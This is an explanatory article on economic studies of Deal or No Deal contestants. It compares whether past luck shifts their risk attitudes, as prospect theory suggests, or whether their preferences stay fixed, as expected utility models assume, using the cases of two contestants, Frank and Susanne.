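# Deal or No Deal contestants and path-dependent risk attitudes

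## The game, two contestants and the question they raise

*Deal or No Deal* is a TV game show in which a contestant chooses in each round between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble on the contents of a closed briefcase. On 1 January 2005, a contestant named Frank reached the last round of the Dutch edition. Two prizes remained, €10 and €10,000, and his case was equally likely to hold either. The show's "banker" offered him €6,000 to stop. Frank refused, opened his case and won €10.

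The gamble Frank chose was worth €5,005 on average, almost €1,000 less than the sum he turned down. Earlier in the game, he had lost his chance at far larger amounts through bad luck. If that luck affected his choice, his decision is an example of path dependence, in which a person facing the same options chooses differently depending on how they got there. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied 151 contestants and attributed refusals like his to past luck. Other economists explain such choices with preferences that stay the same throughout the game.

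### The rules and the banker

The Dutch production company Endemol developed the game, which first aired in the Netherlands in December 2002. A contestant begins by picking one of 26 briefcases. Each holds one of 26 amounts, which in the Dutch edition range from €0.01 to €5,000,000. The contestant knows the amounts but not which case holds which. Her own case stays shut. In the first round she opens six of the others, which rules out the amounts inside them. The banker then offers to buy her case. If she answers "Deal", she takes the money and the game ends. If she answers "No Deal", she opens more cases and hears a new offer. A contestant who refuses all nine offers gets whatever is in her case. She may consult a friend or relative sitting nearby, so a couple or a family makes some of these decisions together.

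The offers follow a pattern that a regular viewer can learn. Post and colleagues recorded these averages, as a percentage of the average remaining prize:

| Round | Cases opened | Prizes left | Netherlands | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20 | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 34% | 34% | 36% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 77% | 59% | 62% |
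| 6 | 1 | 5 | 88% | 72% | 73% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 96% | 98% | 92% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 106% | 103% | 98% |

The last Dutch figures are based on very few people, with only five contestants still playing in round 8 and two in round 9. The climb is regular enough to describe with a short formula. If *b* is the fraction the banker offers in round *r*, the next fraction is roughly *b* + (1 − *b*)*ρ*^(9 − *r*), where *ρ* is a constant between about 0.74 and 0.83 depending on the edition. Each offer closes part of the remaining gap to 100%, and later offers close a larger share of it. The third Dutch round averaged 34%, from which the formula predicts about 56% for the fourth; the actual average was 61%. Across the three countries, the formula accounts for roughly 95% of the variation in the offers measured in money.

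A contestant can learn nothing about her own case from the offers. Only an independent auditor knows where the prizes are, and Post and colleagues found no correlation between the generosity of an offer and the relative value of the prize in the contestant's case. Their study excluded the daily Italian, French and Spanish editions, in which the banker does know and contestants therefore have reason to look for hints in each offer.

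The banker also makes generous offers to losers. In the seventh round of the German show, contestants whom Post and colleagues classed as losers received offers averaging 107% of their average remaining prize, against 76% for winners. The researchers suggest that the producers may have understood that unlucky contestants are more willing to gamble, and raised the offers to keep the choice interesting to watch.

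### Frank and Susanne

In round 2, Frank opened five cases, including those with €5,000,000 and €1,000,000, and his average remaining prize fell from €383,427 to €64,502. By round 6 the average had risen to €102,006. Five prizes were left: €0.50, €10, €20, €10,000 and €500,000. The €500,000 prize accounted for almost all of the average. The banker offered €75,000, or 74% of the average, and Frank said no.

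The next case he opened held the €500,000. The average of the remaining prizes dropped to €2,508 and the offer to €2,400, which he refused. In round 8, after he had eliminated the €0.50, the average was €3,343 and the offer was €3,500, or 105% of the average. He refused again and opened the case with €20. He then had to choose between a certain €6,000, which was 120% of the average, and an even chance of €10 or €10,000.

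Frank's loss during this decline was a paper loss, meaning that his expected winnings fell before the game had ended or any money had changed hands.

Susanne, who appeared in the German edition on 23 August 2006, had the opposite experience. She lost the top prize of €250,000 in round 2, when the average of her remaining prizes was €21,431, but that average rose in every later round. By round 6 she had €0.50, €1,000, €2,500, €100,000 and €150,000 left, an average of €50,700, and she refused €31,400. She then opened the case with €2,500 and refused €46,000. Next she opened the one with €0.50 and refused €75,300, which was 90% of her average. The next case held €1,000, which left only the two large prizes. The banker offered €125,000, exactly their average. Susanne had hesitated in earlier rounds, but she refused this offer firmly, and her case held €150,000.

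Most contestants were more cautious. On average, Dutch players accepted an offer worth 76% of the average of their remaining prizes, while German and American players accepted about 92% and 91%.

The final round shows a contestant's attitude to risk most clearly, because no further offers follow it. In earlier rounds, a contestant who refuses an offer will also hear the next one. The continuation value is what refusing is worth, including the option to accept a later offer, and it can exceed the average remaining prize. If Frank had known in round eight that the banker would offer €6,000 if the €10,000 prize survived, he would have had a two-in-three chance of that offer and a one-in-three chance of a trivial one, or about €4,005 on average. That is more than the €3,500 he refused. He could not know the next offer so exactly, but his refusal was less reckless than it looks from the percentage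 alone. When he refused €6,000 in the final round, there was no later offer to justify the risk.

### Why economists study the show

Economists have trouble measuring attitudes to risk when large sums are involved. Laboratory budgets are limited, so the stakes in experiments rarely exceed a month's income. Outside the laboratory the sums are larger, but researchers don't know what people believe about their chances. An investor who holds few shares may dislike risk or may simply expect poor returns, and a researcher cannot tell which from the portfolio alone. A contestant in *Deal or No Deal* can win or lose the price of a house, knows the odds, and needs no skill to accept or refuse an offer. She also faces a series of these choices, with chance events in between.

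Post and colleagues studied 51 Dutch, 47 German and 53 American contestants in episodes broadcast between 2002 and 2007. The average initial prize was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €25,000 in Germany and €105,000 in the United States. The first German series used 20 prizes and eight rounds, and the researchers treated it as the ordinary game without its first round. Dutch and German contestants won their places through a quiz, while the American producers chose contestants individually, apparently in part for their looks and personality.

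### Expected utility and the irrelevance of the path

The expected value of a gamble is the average of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities; in this game it is the average remaining prize. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky (1984), someone who prefers $800 to an 80% chance of $1,000 is risk averse, because both options have an expected value of $800. Frank's last choice was clearly risk seeking. Post and colleagues describe Susanne's the same way, although her offer equaled the expected value, so a person indifferent to risk might also have refused it.

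Expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices, holds that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility depends on final wealth. Under this theory, people are risk averse if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so that going from $100 to $200 adds more than going from $1,100 to $1,200.

Suppose a contestant has savings of €10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She faces an even chance of winning €12,500 or nothing, with an expected value of €6,250. She will end with either €10,000, which has a utility of 100, or €22,500, which has a utility of 150. The average is 125, which is also the utility of having €15,625 for certain. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values exactly as much as the gamble, is therefore €5,625. She should accept any final offer above that amount and refuse any below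 it.

Imagine now that two people with these savings and this utility function reach the same gamble, one after opening a case with €500,000 in it and the other after clearing away a string of tiny prizes. Neither has yet received or paid anything, so both still have €10,000 in the bank. With *W* for savings, *B* for the offer, *x* and *y* for the two prizes and *u* for utility, each of them should accept when

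*u*(*W* + *B*) > ½*u*(*W* + *x*) + ½*u*(*W* + *y*).

This condition does not include the contents of the cases a contestant opened earlier. Luck determines which gamble and offer she faces, so she may well accept in one round and refuse in another. But for a given gamble and offer, her choice does not depend on how she reached them. A theorist could let the utility function change with past outcomes, but would have to give up the assumption of fixed preferences that produced this result.

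### Prospect theory and the experiments of 1990

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, allows past events to affect people's choices. It holds that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than final wealth. They count amounts above this point as gains and amounts below it as losses. People also show loss aversion, which means they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Each further euro matters less to them as they move away from the reference point, which tends to make them risk averse among gains and risk seeking among losses.

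Much then depends on where the reference point lies. If it is the money a contestant had when she walked into the studio, she can never lose, because the show never asks her to pay. If she has begun to count on €100,000, a prize of €10,000 is a painful loss. Kahneman and Tversky allowed for reference points based on expectations, and remarked that someone who has not come to terms with a loss may accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. They did not specify how the reference point moves over time. If it is sticky, meaning that it adjusts only partly after good or bad luck, two people facing identical prizes can regard different ones as losses.

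Experimental evidence that earlier outcomes affect choices is older than the show. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, reported experiments, some with real money, on how a previous gain or loss affects the next choice. Richard Thaler later co-wrote the 2008 study. In one pair of problems, people who had just won or lost $30 could stop or take an even chance of winning or losing $9. According to *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), a post on Reading the Markets, a blog for traders, 77% took the bet after the gain and 60% turned it down after the loss.

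Thaler and Johnson used the term "house-money effect" for people's greater willingness to gamble after a gain. They proposed that a gambler who is ahead sees a loss as a reduction in winnings, and so feels it less, until the winnings run out.

Prior losses usually made people more careful, except when a gamble could win back the whole loss. In *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri (2016) stress this exception in their review. According to the blog, about 70% of participants took the risk in that situation. Thaler's 1999 summary puts the share at 60%, and the share who gambled after a gain at 70%, so these percentages are approximate. The break-even effect is this greater willingness to gamble when a bet could recover an earlier loss. Thaler and Johnson connected it with betting on long shots at the end of a losing day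 at the races. A bettor who is $30 down can try to get even by staking $30 on an even-money favourite, but a $2 bet at 15 to 1 could also win back the $30 and risks far less.

Later experiments have given mixed support. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, asked male students at a Chinese military medical university whether they would take an even chance of winning or losing ¥100. When asked to imagine that they had just won ¥100 in the same game, 52% said they would bet, compared with about 34% when asked to imagine that the ¥100 was an allowance. This is the house-money effect again, though the students were only answering a questionnaire. Schneider and colleagues found the reverse in two experiments with hypothetical gambles. Participants who faced a run of gambles with only positive outcomes took fewer risks on the other choices, and those who faced only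 negative outcomes took more. All participants received the better result of their chosen gambles about half the time, so the design separated the effect of having more money from that of having won more often, which most earlier experiments had not done.

Susanne's choice fits the house-money effect well. Even the smaller of her two final prizes was €100,000, several times the average prize she had started with, and she was risking only part of her paper gains. Frank's choice is harder to explain as an attempt to break even, because the €10,000 he hoped for was far below both the €102,006 average prize in round 6 and the €75,000 offer he had refused in that round. His gamble gave him a chance to break even only if his idea of what he could win had already fallen most of the way to the prizes that remained.

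## The case that past luck changes risk attitudes

Frank and Susanne were extreme cases among the 151 contestants, and either might have gambled the same way after different luck. Post and colleagues therefore based their argument on the whole sample. They compared how often lucky and unlucky contestants accepted an offer, then fitted an expected utility model and a prospect theory model to the choices to see which predicted them better.

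### Losers, winners and everyone else

The comparison needed a definition of bad luck. The average remaining prize is a poor guide, because it can depend on a single briefcase, as Frank's did in round 6. Post and colleagues therefore looked one case ahead. If *n* prizes remain and their average is *x̄*, the average after the next case will lie between these two values:

best case = (*n x̄* − smallest prize) / (*n* − 1)

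worst case = (*n x̄* − largest prize) / (*n* − 1)

A contestant counts as a loser in a given round if even the best outcome of her next pick would leave her in the lowest third for that round. She counts as a winner if even the worst outcome would leave her in the highest third. In round 8, for example, Susanne's worst case was an average prize of €50,500, about twice the average she started with. Everyone else is neutral, including the rare contestant who meets both conditions.

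The table gives the share of choices that were "Deal" in each group. It leaves out the first round, in which nobody accepted.

| | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

In all three countries, neutral contestants accepted offers most often and losers least often, even though the banker was generous to losers. In rounds 7 and 8 of the German show, losers refused all 24 offers, although those in round 8 averaged 117% of the average remaining prize.

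One objection is that losers are playing for less money, and people may care less about risk when less is at stake. Post and colleagues had two replies. First, most losers still had thousands or tens of thousands of euros at stake, and other studies usually find people risk averse about such sums. Second, if small stakes made losers bold, large stakes should have made winners cautious, yet winners also accepted offers less often than neutral contestants. This second reply depends entirely on how solid the result for winners is.

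### One utility curve for every stake

These percentages take no account of the particular prizes and offers each contestant faced. To allow for them, the researchers estimated a utility function with a flexible shape:

*u*(*x*) = [1 − exp(−*α*(*W* + *x*)^(1 − *β*))] / *α*

Here *x* is the amount won and *W* is the contestant's initial wealth. The parameters *α* and *β* control how the curve bends, and so whether aversion to risk stays in proportion to the stakes or grows faster than they do. The researchers estimated *W* along with *α* and *β* because they could not observe contestants' wealth and did not know whether contestants took it into account.

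Post and colleagues assumed that a contestant looks one round ahead. She compares the utility of the current offer with the average utility of the offers she might hear next, which she can predict from the banker's usual pattern. Recordings of the show support this assumption, since hosts dwell on what will happen to the next offer and contestants often say they will play just one more round. The shortcut understates the value of continuing in early rounds because it ignores the right to refuse later offers. But when they repeated the analysis with contestants who plan to the end, their estimates barely changed. The two methods are identical in the final round.

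People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model gives the probability that a contestant will refuse an offer. This probability is 50% when continuing and stopping are equally attractive, and it moves further from 50% as the difference in attractiveness grows relative to the spread of possible outcomes. The researchers chose the parameter values that made the contestants' actual choices most probable.

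For the Dutch show, the resulting curve implies the following certainty equivalents for an even chance of a prize or nothing:

| Prize | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €500 | €497 | 99% |
| €10,000 | €5,000 | €4,730 | 95% |
| €100,000 | €50,000 | €31,850 | 64% |
| €1,000,000 | €500,000 | €70,500 | 14% |

The last row is hard to believe, since few people would give up an even chance of a million euros for €70,500. It results from fitting a single curve to every contestant. The curve must be almost straight at low stakes, because losers kept refusing good offers, and bend sharply at high stakes, because some contestants took large offers well below the average of their remaining prizes. It then predicts that winners, who are playing for the largest sums, will stop earlier than they did. It also predicts that losers will stop too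 early, because the estimated curve never implies risk seeking and some losers refused offers above the average of their remaining prizes. In Germany the model did not fit significantly better than one in which every contestant is indifferent to risk.

The wealth estimate is also odd. The Dutch figure is €75,203, about three years of median household income and far less than a person's lifetime wealth. If contestants counted everything they would ever earn, a game worth a few thousand euros would barely change their total wealth, and under the theory they would be almost indifferent to risk at those stakes.

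### A reference point that lags behind

The prospect theory model replaces total wealth with gains and losses around a reference point *R*. An amount *x* has the value

*v*(*x*) = (*x* − *R*)^*k* if *x* is above *R*

*v*(*x*) = −*λ*(*R* − *x*)^*k* if *x* is at or below *R*

The parameter *λ* measures loss aversion, and a value of 2 means that a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain. When *k* is below 1, each further euro of gain or loss matters less than the one before.

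Post and colleagues illustrated the model with a final-round gamble between €25,000 and €75,000, worth €50,000 on average. They used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, with *λ* at 2.25 and *k* at 0.88.

A contestant with no particular history might take €50,000 as her reference point. She then sees an even chance of losing or gaining €25,000. Because she weighs the loss more heavily than the gain, her certainty equivalent is €44,169, and she accepts any higher offer.

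Suppose instead that she had been playing for much more and still has €75,000 in mind. She sees the gamble as an even chance of losing €50,000 or losing nothing. A sure €50,000 would leave her €25,000 short, and in this model a certain loss of €25,000 feels worse than an even chance of losing twice that much. Her certainty equivalent rises to €52,255, so she would turn down an offer of €50,000, the expected value.

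A contestant who had been playing for much less might have a reference point of €25,000. Both prizes are then gains, so loss aversion plays no part and her certainty equivalent is €47,745. She would refuse €46,000, which the neutral contestant would accept, but she would still accept €50,000. In this example, the house-money effect makes her less cautious but not risk seeking.

The choice of reference point therefore decides the answer, and nobody can observe it. The researchers estimated it from the choices with the formula

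*R* = (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂*d*₂ + *θ*₃*d*₀) × *B*

where *B* is the current offer. The term *d*₀ is the change in the average remaining prize since the start of the game, divided by the current average, and *d*₂ is the same measure for the last two rounds. If *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are zero, the reference point is a fixed fraction of the offer and past luck has no separate influence. If they are negative, it is sticky, so it stays relatively high after a fall in the average and relatively low after a rise. The researchers also kept *R* between the smallest and largest offers that could come next, on the assumption that contestants give up on sums they can no longer reach.

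| | *λ* | *k* | *θ*₁ | *θ*₂ | *θ*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.375 | 0.516 | 0.474 | −0.285 | −0.028 |
| Germany | 4.501 | 0.486 | 1.096 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
| United States | 4.528 | 0.836 | 1.163 | 0.031 | −0.093 |

Five of the six estimates for *θ*₂ and *θ*₃ are negative and statistically significant, and the sixth, the American *θ*₂, is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the last two rounds (*θ*₂) is larger in magnitude in the Netherlands, while the coefficient for the start of the game (*θ*₃) is larger in Germany and the United States.

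The prospect theory model correctly predicted 85% of Dutch choices, compared with 76% for expected utility. The figures were 89% and 85% in Germany, and 91% and 89% in the United States. These percentages make both models look better than they are, because most choices are refusals. Someone who predicted "No Deal" every time would have been right 77% of the time in the Netherlands, 89% in Germany and 87% in the United States. A better test is the probability each model gave to the choices people made. The geometric mean of that probability was 69% under expected utility and 73% under prospect theory in the Netherlands, 71% and 74% in Germany, and 77% and 80% in the United States. The improvement is modest but statistically significant in each country. The prospect theory model also has six adjustable parameters, compared with four for expected utility.

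### Applying the model to Frank and Susanne

Post and colleagues did not publish predictions for the two final choices, but their estimates are enough to calculate them.

When Frank heard his last offer, his average remaining prize was €5,005. It had been €2,508 two rounds earlier and €391,411 at the start. This makes *d*₂ about 0.5 and *d*₀ about −77, and the formula gives

*R* = (0.474 − 0.285 × 0.499 + 0.028 × 77.2) × €6,000 ≈ €14,960.

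He could no longer win that much, so the cap lowers his reference point to €10,000. The gamble then offers him an even chance of losing nothing or losing €9,990, and its certainty equivalent is about €7,400. That is well above the €6,000 offer, and the model predicts a 76% chance that he will refuse.

Much of this result comes from the cap. If the reference point stayed at €14,960 and the other estimates were unchanged, even the €10,000 prize would feel like a loss. The certainty equivalent would fall to about €5,700, and Frank would be slightly more likely to accept. A reference point of €75,000, the offer he refused in round 6, would lower the certainty equivalent further, to about €5,100. In this model, Frank gambles because his expectations have fallen far enough for €10,000 to feel like breaking even.

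Susanne's average was €125,000 in the last round, up from €62,750 two rounds earlier and €25,003 at the start. Using the German estimates,

*R* = (1.096 − 0.026 × 0.498 − 0.052 × 0.800) × €125,000 ≈ €130,200.

The contestant's reference point is higher than the €125,000 offer, so accepting the offer would count as a loss of about €5,200. The certainty equivalent of her gamble is about €125,400, almost the same as the offer, and the model predicts a 52% chance that she will refuse.

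| | Frank | Susanne |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | €6,000 | €125,000 |
| Certainty equivalent, expected utility | €4,700 | €120,200 |
| Chance of refusal, expected utility | 28% | 34% |
| Certainty equivalent, prospect theory | €7,400 | €125,400 |
| Chance of refusal, prospect theory | 76% | 52% |

Prospect theory does better in both cases, but the house money effect explains little of Susanne's refusal. If she had seen both prizes as gains, the German estimates would put her certainty equivalent at about €112,000, and she should have taken the offer. Her earlier good luck makes refusal less likely in the model. Without the two terms for past luck, her reference point would be €137,000 and her chance of refusing about 68%.

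The formula has the same feature for German winners generally. It divides changes by the current average, so a collapse like Frank's can produce a number as low as −77, but no rise can produce a number above 1. Past gains can therefore lower a German contestant's reference point by at most 7.8% of the offer. The reference point starts at 109.6% of the offer, so it always stays above the offer unless the cap applies. The better fit in Germany therefore cannot come from winners who see every remaining prize as a gain, as the lucky contestant in the €25,000 or €75,000 example does.

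### Losses matter more than gains

The raw choices show the same imbalance. Across the three countries, losers accepted 23 of 301 offers, about 13 percentage points below the neutral contestants, who accepted 60 of 288. Winners accepted 49 of 301, less than 5 points below the neutral group. Post and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. A rough calculation that treats every choice as independent puts the gap for losers at 4.6 standard errors and the gap for winners at 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

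The evidence from the Dutch winners looks even weaker when the rounds are separated. In rounds 3 and 4, winners accepted 4 of 31 offers, compared with 13 of 30 for neutral contestants. From round 5 onwards, they accepted 14 of 24, compared with 9 of 23 for the neutral group. The winners' lower overall acceptance rate therefore comes from the middle of the game and reverses later, when their luck had had longer to build up. The reversal is weak evidence on its own, because the groups are small and the most cautious players had already left, but it is not what a strong house-money effect would produce.

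The researchers also estimated the expected utility model separately for each group. Only losers came out as risk seeking, and they did so in all three countries. Low stakes alone would not explain why Dutch losers took more risk than neutral contestants in Germany or the United States, because the average Dutch loser was playing for more money. However, the countries also differed in wealth and in how their shows chose contestants.

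The estimates for winners conflict. The table shows the certainty equivalent of a gamble with an even chance of a prize or nothing, as a share of the gamble's expected value, so a higher figure means less risk aversion.

| | Prize | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €10,000 | 39% | 63% |
| Netherlands | €100,000 | 15% | 22% |
| Germany | €10,000 | 91% | 95% |
| Germany | €100,000 | 49% | 61% |
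| United States | €10,000 | 99% | 93% |
| United States | €100,000 | 86% | 65% |

Dutch and German winners appear less risk averse than neutral contestants. American winners appear more risk averse than neutral contestants at both of these prizes and slightly more risk averse at €1,000, but less risk averse at €1,000,000. Post and colleagues wrote that losers and winners were both bolder than neutral contestants in all three editions. Their estimates support this for losers, but not for American winners over most of this range.

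Other work gives the house-money effect some support. *Risky Choice in the Limelight* (Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2016) found in two experiments that people took more risk when a game went much better or much worse than they had expected. Two of those researchers had worked on the original study. Rae and Pyke also reported some evidence of both effects in a separate analysis of contestants on the show.

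Post and his co-authors neither accepted nor rejected expected utility theory or prospect theory. A utility function that had risk-seeking stretches and changed with earlier outcomes might fit the choices better than the one they used, though they pointed out that it would blur the line between the two theories. Their main claim was that any theory explaining these choices has to account for the influence of earlier outcomes and of the amounts contestants had come to expect.

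## The case that preferences stay fixed

People differ in how much risk they will accept, and those differences could explain bold choices in *Deal or No Deal* without anyone's attitude changing during a game. On this account, Frank and Susanne were willing to gamble before they opened a case, and luck only determined which gambles they faced. The show's format supports this account because refusing an offer often brings a better one and cautious contestants leave early.

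### What a refusal is worth

Korsos and Polson (2018), in *Analyzing Risky Choices*, solved the game backwards. They started with the last round, where a contestant compares the offer with an even chance of two prizes. Once they knew what she would do there, they could calculate what it was worth to reach that round, and then do the same for the round before it. This gives the continuation value of each refusal. They used the utility function

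*u*(*x*) = (*x*^(1 − *γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

where *x* is the money won and *γ* is the contestant's relative risk aversion. She is indifferent to risk if *γ* is 0, risk averse if it is positive and risk seeking if it is negative. When *γ* is 1, the logarithm of *x* replaces the formula, and an even chance of two prizes is worth the square root of their product. Because *γ* is constant, multiplying every prize by ten also multiplies her certainty equivalent by ten.

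In an example from Korsos and Polson, $750, $500 and $25 remain, the contestant has logarithmic utility, and the banker always offers the average of the remaining prizes, which is now $425. If she refuses, the next offer will be $625, $387.50 or $262.50, depending on which prize she eliminates. These three offers also average $425, so refusing adds risk without any expected gain. Refusing is worth about $399 to her, so she should accept. (The paper misprints $262.50 as 137.5 in places, but its calculation uses the correct figure.)

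Bankers on television usually offer less than the average until late in the game. Korsos and Polson therefore repeated the example with a less generous formula from the American show's website. With three prizes left, the offer is 30.5% of the largest plus half the smallest, which comes to $241.25. With two left, it is 35.5% of the largest plus half the smallest. A contestant with logarithmic utility can then expect the following if she refuses:

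| Prizes left | Next offer | Value of the final gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 and $500 | $516.25 | $612 | No Deal |
| $750 and $25 | $278.75 | $137 | Deal |
| $500 and $25 | $190.00 | $112 | Deal |

Refusing is now worth about $319, almost a third more than the current offer. Even a very cautious contestant, with *γ* as high as 4.5, should refuse. Korsos and Polson therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, that contestants keep playing while two large prizes remain.

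The 2008 study's rule for classifying winners offers another explanation for their behavior. A contestant counts as a winner only if her average prize would still be high after losing the largest one, so she usually has at least two large prizes left. A neutral contestant is more likely to depend on a single large prize, which gives her more reason to accept an offer. Winners could therefore accept fewer offers than neutral contestants even if luck didn't change anyone's preferences. This weakens the comparison of acceptance rates, but not the fitted models, which account for the remaining prizes.

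Most of the continuation value in the example comes from the next offer. A contestant who thought only about the contents of the cases would value the gamble at $211 and accept $241.25. If she considered the next offer but nothing later, refusing would be worth $301, compared with $319 if she planned to the end. Korsos and Polson criticised the 2008 study for assuming short-sighted contestants, but its model already included the next offer, and letting contestants plan to the end made little difference. Post and colleagues added that planning matters less in late rounds, when few offers remain and the offers rise more slowly.

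### Susanne, Frank and the last offer

In round 8, Susanne refused €75,300 with €1,000, €100,000 and €150,000 left. Korsos and Polson assumed she could foresee that the next offer would equal the average of the two prizes left, as it did. She could therefore expect an offer of €50,500, €75,500 or €125,000. With logarithmic utility, the chance at these offers is worth about €78,100, so refusing was the better choice. Both this refusal and her refusal of €46,000 in round 7 are the better choice for any *γ* below about 1.54. Korsos and Polson didn't calculate limits for the earlier rounds, but argued that these were unlikely to be lower, because offers were low and about to rise.

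Most contestants would probably meet that condition. Gee (2007) reports in *Risky Choice and Type-Uncertainty in "Deal or No Deal?"* that researchers who count only winnings and ignore savings estimate an average *γ* of about 0.5 in Italy and between 0.45 and 0.66 in Australia. Gee's own estimate for Britain is about 0.6. Susanne could have been more cautious than average and still have refused every offer before the last.

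Frank's choices put a tighter limit on *γ*. The same method implies that he needed a *γ* below about 0.25 to refuse €2,400 in round 7 and €3,500 in round 8, even if he foresaw how generous the next offers would be. That makes him bolder than the average contestant, but still slightly risk averse.

In the last round there is no continuation value left, and no risk-averse person should refuse an offer at or above the average prize. Korsos and Polson suggested that contestants also enjoy playing on, with an audience cheering and the cameras running. They treated this enjoyment as a sum of money, *b*, added to both possible prizes. A contestant then refuses the offer *B* if

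*u*(*B*) ≤ ½*u*(*x* + *b*) + ½*u*(*y* + *b*).

If Susanne's *γ* was 1.54, the highest value that fits her earlier choices, *b* must be at least €3,762. That is 3% of her €125,000 offer, and a moment on television could plausibly be worth that much to her.

Korsos and Polson gave no figure for Frank, but we can calculate one from the same condition. With logarithmic utility it becomes (10 + *b*)(10,000 + *b*) = 6,000², so *b* is about €2,800, nearly half his offer. However, Frank refused the offer in round 8, which a contestant with logarithmic utility would have accepted unless enjoyment had already influenced that choice. At the lower levels of risk aversion that fit his earlier refusals, Frank needs between €1,000 and €1,550 of enjoyment, which is still a large share of the €6,000 offer.

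Enjoyment worth a fixed sum would also matter most when little money is at stake, so it could make losers bolder than winners without changing their preferences. But five of the 13 losers who reached round nine in the 2008 sample took the money, so enjoyment cannot have been decisive for everyone. Korsos and Polson did not measure enjoyment separately, and a large enough value of *b* can explain any final refusal.

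Frank may also have liked risk all along. All nine of his refusals fit a constant *γ* of about −0.36 or lower. Korsos and Polson pointed out that a contestant's choices cannot easily contradict this kind of explanation. Each refusal puts an upper limit on her risk aversion, but only an acceptance puts a lower limit on it, and accepting ends the game. Researchers therefore never see a contestant prove herself cautious and then become bold.

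Post and colleagues thought this explanation implausible because it requires Frank to accept unfair gambles of this size whatever his history. With a *γ* of −0.36, he would also turn down €290,000 for an even chance of €500,000 or nothing. Yet some contestants take unfair gambles for substantial sums. In *Deal or no Deal? That is the Question*, Brooks, Faff and colleagues found that 8 of 102 Australian contestants refused an offer above their average remaining prize when that average exceeded $10,000. The argument depends on whether those eight had been unlucky beforehand, which the count alone does not show.

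Korsos and Polson analysed only two contestants, Frank and Susanne. They showed that fixed preferences can account for their choices up to the last round, but did not test whether fixed preferences fit the other 149 contestants better than a changing reference point does.

### Who is still playing in round nine

Only 39 of the 151 contestants in the 2008 study received the last offer: 2 in the Netherlands, 23 in Germany and 14 in the United States. They had all refused every earlier offer (eight in the standard game, seven in the shorter German series), so most contestants who dislike risk had already left the game.

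Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2012) warned in *Dual Criteria Decisions* that studying only late choices would produce a serious selection bias. In their British data, 39% of contestants reached the last round. In a hypothetical group of 100 contestants, half are cautious and accept 30% of offers, while the other half are bold and accept 5%. The acceptance rate in the first round is 17.5%. After four rounds, about 12 cautious and 41 bold contestants remain, so the rate drops to about 11% even though no contestant's attitude to risk has changed.

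Differences between contestants may even explain why offers rise. Gee modelled a banker who wants to pay as little as possible but does not know how much risk a contestant will tolerate. The banker's best strategy is to start low and become relatively more generous after each refusal, as he learns that the contestant is willing to take risks. In this model, the game sorts contestants by their attitude to risk.

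Selection could also create a gap in risk-taking between losers and winners. Because the German banker was more generous to losers, those still playing in round 8 had usually refused more tempting offers than winners had, and were probably bolder to begin with. Selection also affects who can suffer a large loss late in the game. In round 6, when Frank refused €75,000, 12 of the 23 remaining Dutch contestants accepted their offers, so only the 11 who refused could suffer a loss like his in the next round.

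Bolder contestants tend to play longer, which gives them more time to see their average prize rise or fall, and these changes move the reference point in Post and colleagues' model. Because the model assumes that all contestants within an edition have the same preferences, an apparent effect of luck could instead reflect differences in boldness between contestants. Post and colleagues acknowledged that allowing for different preferences might improve the fit, but left this to later work.

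Cautious players leaving early cannot explain all of the pattern, because no Dutch contestant accepted an offer in the first two rounds. In round 3, seven of the 17 neutral contestants accepted, compared with two of the 17 losers and one of the 17 winners. The losers accepted less often than the neutral group even though their offers were better, averaging 40% of the remaining prize against 29%. However, these groups are small and their prizes differed.

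### Evidence from other countries

Studies of other national editions strongly support the claim that contestants differ. De Roos and Sarafidis (2010), in *Decision making under risk in Deal or No Deal*, calculated limits on risk aversion for each of 399 Australian contestants and found considerable variation. They then fitted a model in which contestants plan ahead, make some random errors and differ in their attitudes to risk, and it produced plausible levels of risk aversion.

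Bombardini and Trebbi (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, fitted a full planning model to the Italian show, whose prizes reach €500,000. They estimated an average relative risk aversion of about 1, counting contestants' income as well as their winnings, with a standard deviation of roughly the same size. Contestants were almost indifferent to risk at small stakes and risk averse at large ones. A single utility function could describe both, which economists often doubt is possible under expected utility. Other theories fitted the data equally well. Allowing for the Italian banker's inside knowledge did not change their conclusions.

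According to Post and colleagues, Deck, Lee and Reyes reached a similar result for the Mexican edition. They fitted expected utility models to contestants who look one round ahead and to contestants who plan further. Risk aversion was moderate on average, but some contestants were extremely risk averse and others were risk seeking.

None of these three studies reports, among its main findings, a test of whether earlier luck changes preferences. In their models, luck has no effect on preferences. A good fit shows that fixed preferences are a workable description of contestants' choices, but adding past luck might still improve it.

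De Roos and Sarafidis tested for an endowment effect, in which people value a gamble more because they already own it, and could not confirm one. Their model also fitted the data better when it allowed contestants to give good outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. Such optimism, if stable, could explain both final refusals. If Susanne was otherwise indifferent to risk, any optimism would have been enough to make her refuse. Frank would have had to treat his even chance of €10,000 as a chance of about 60%.

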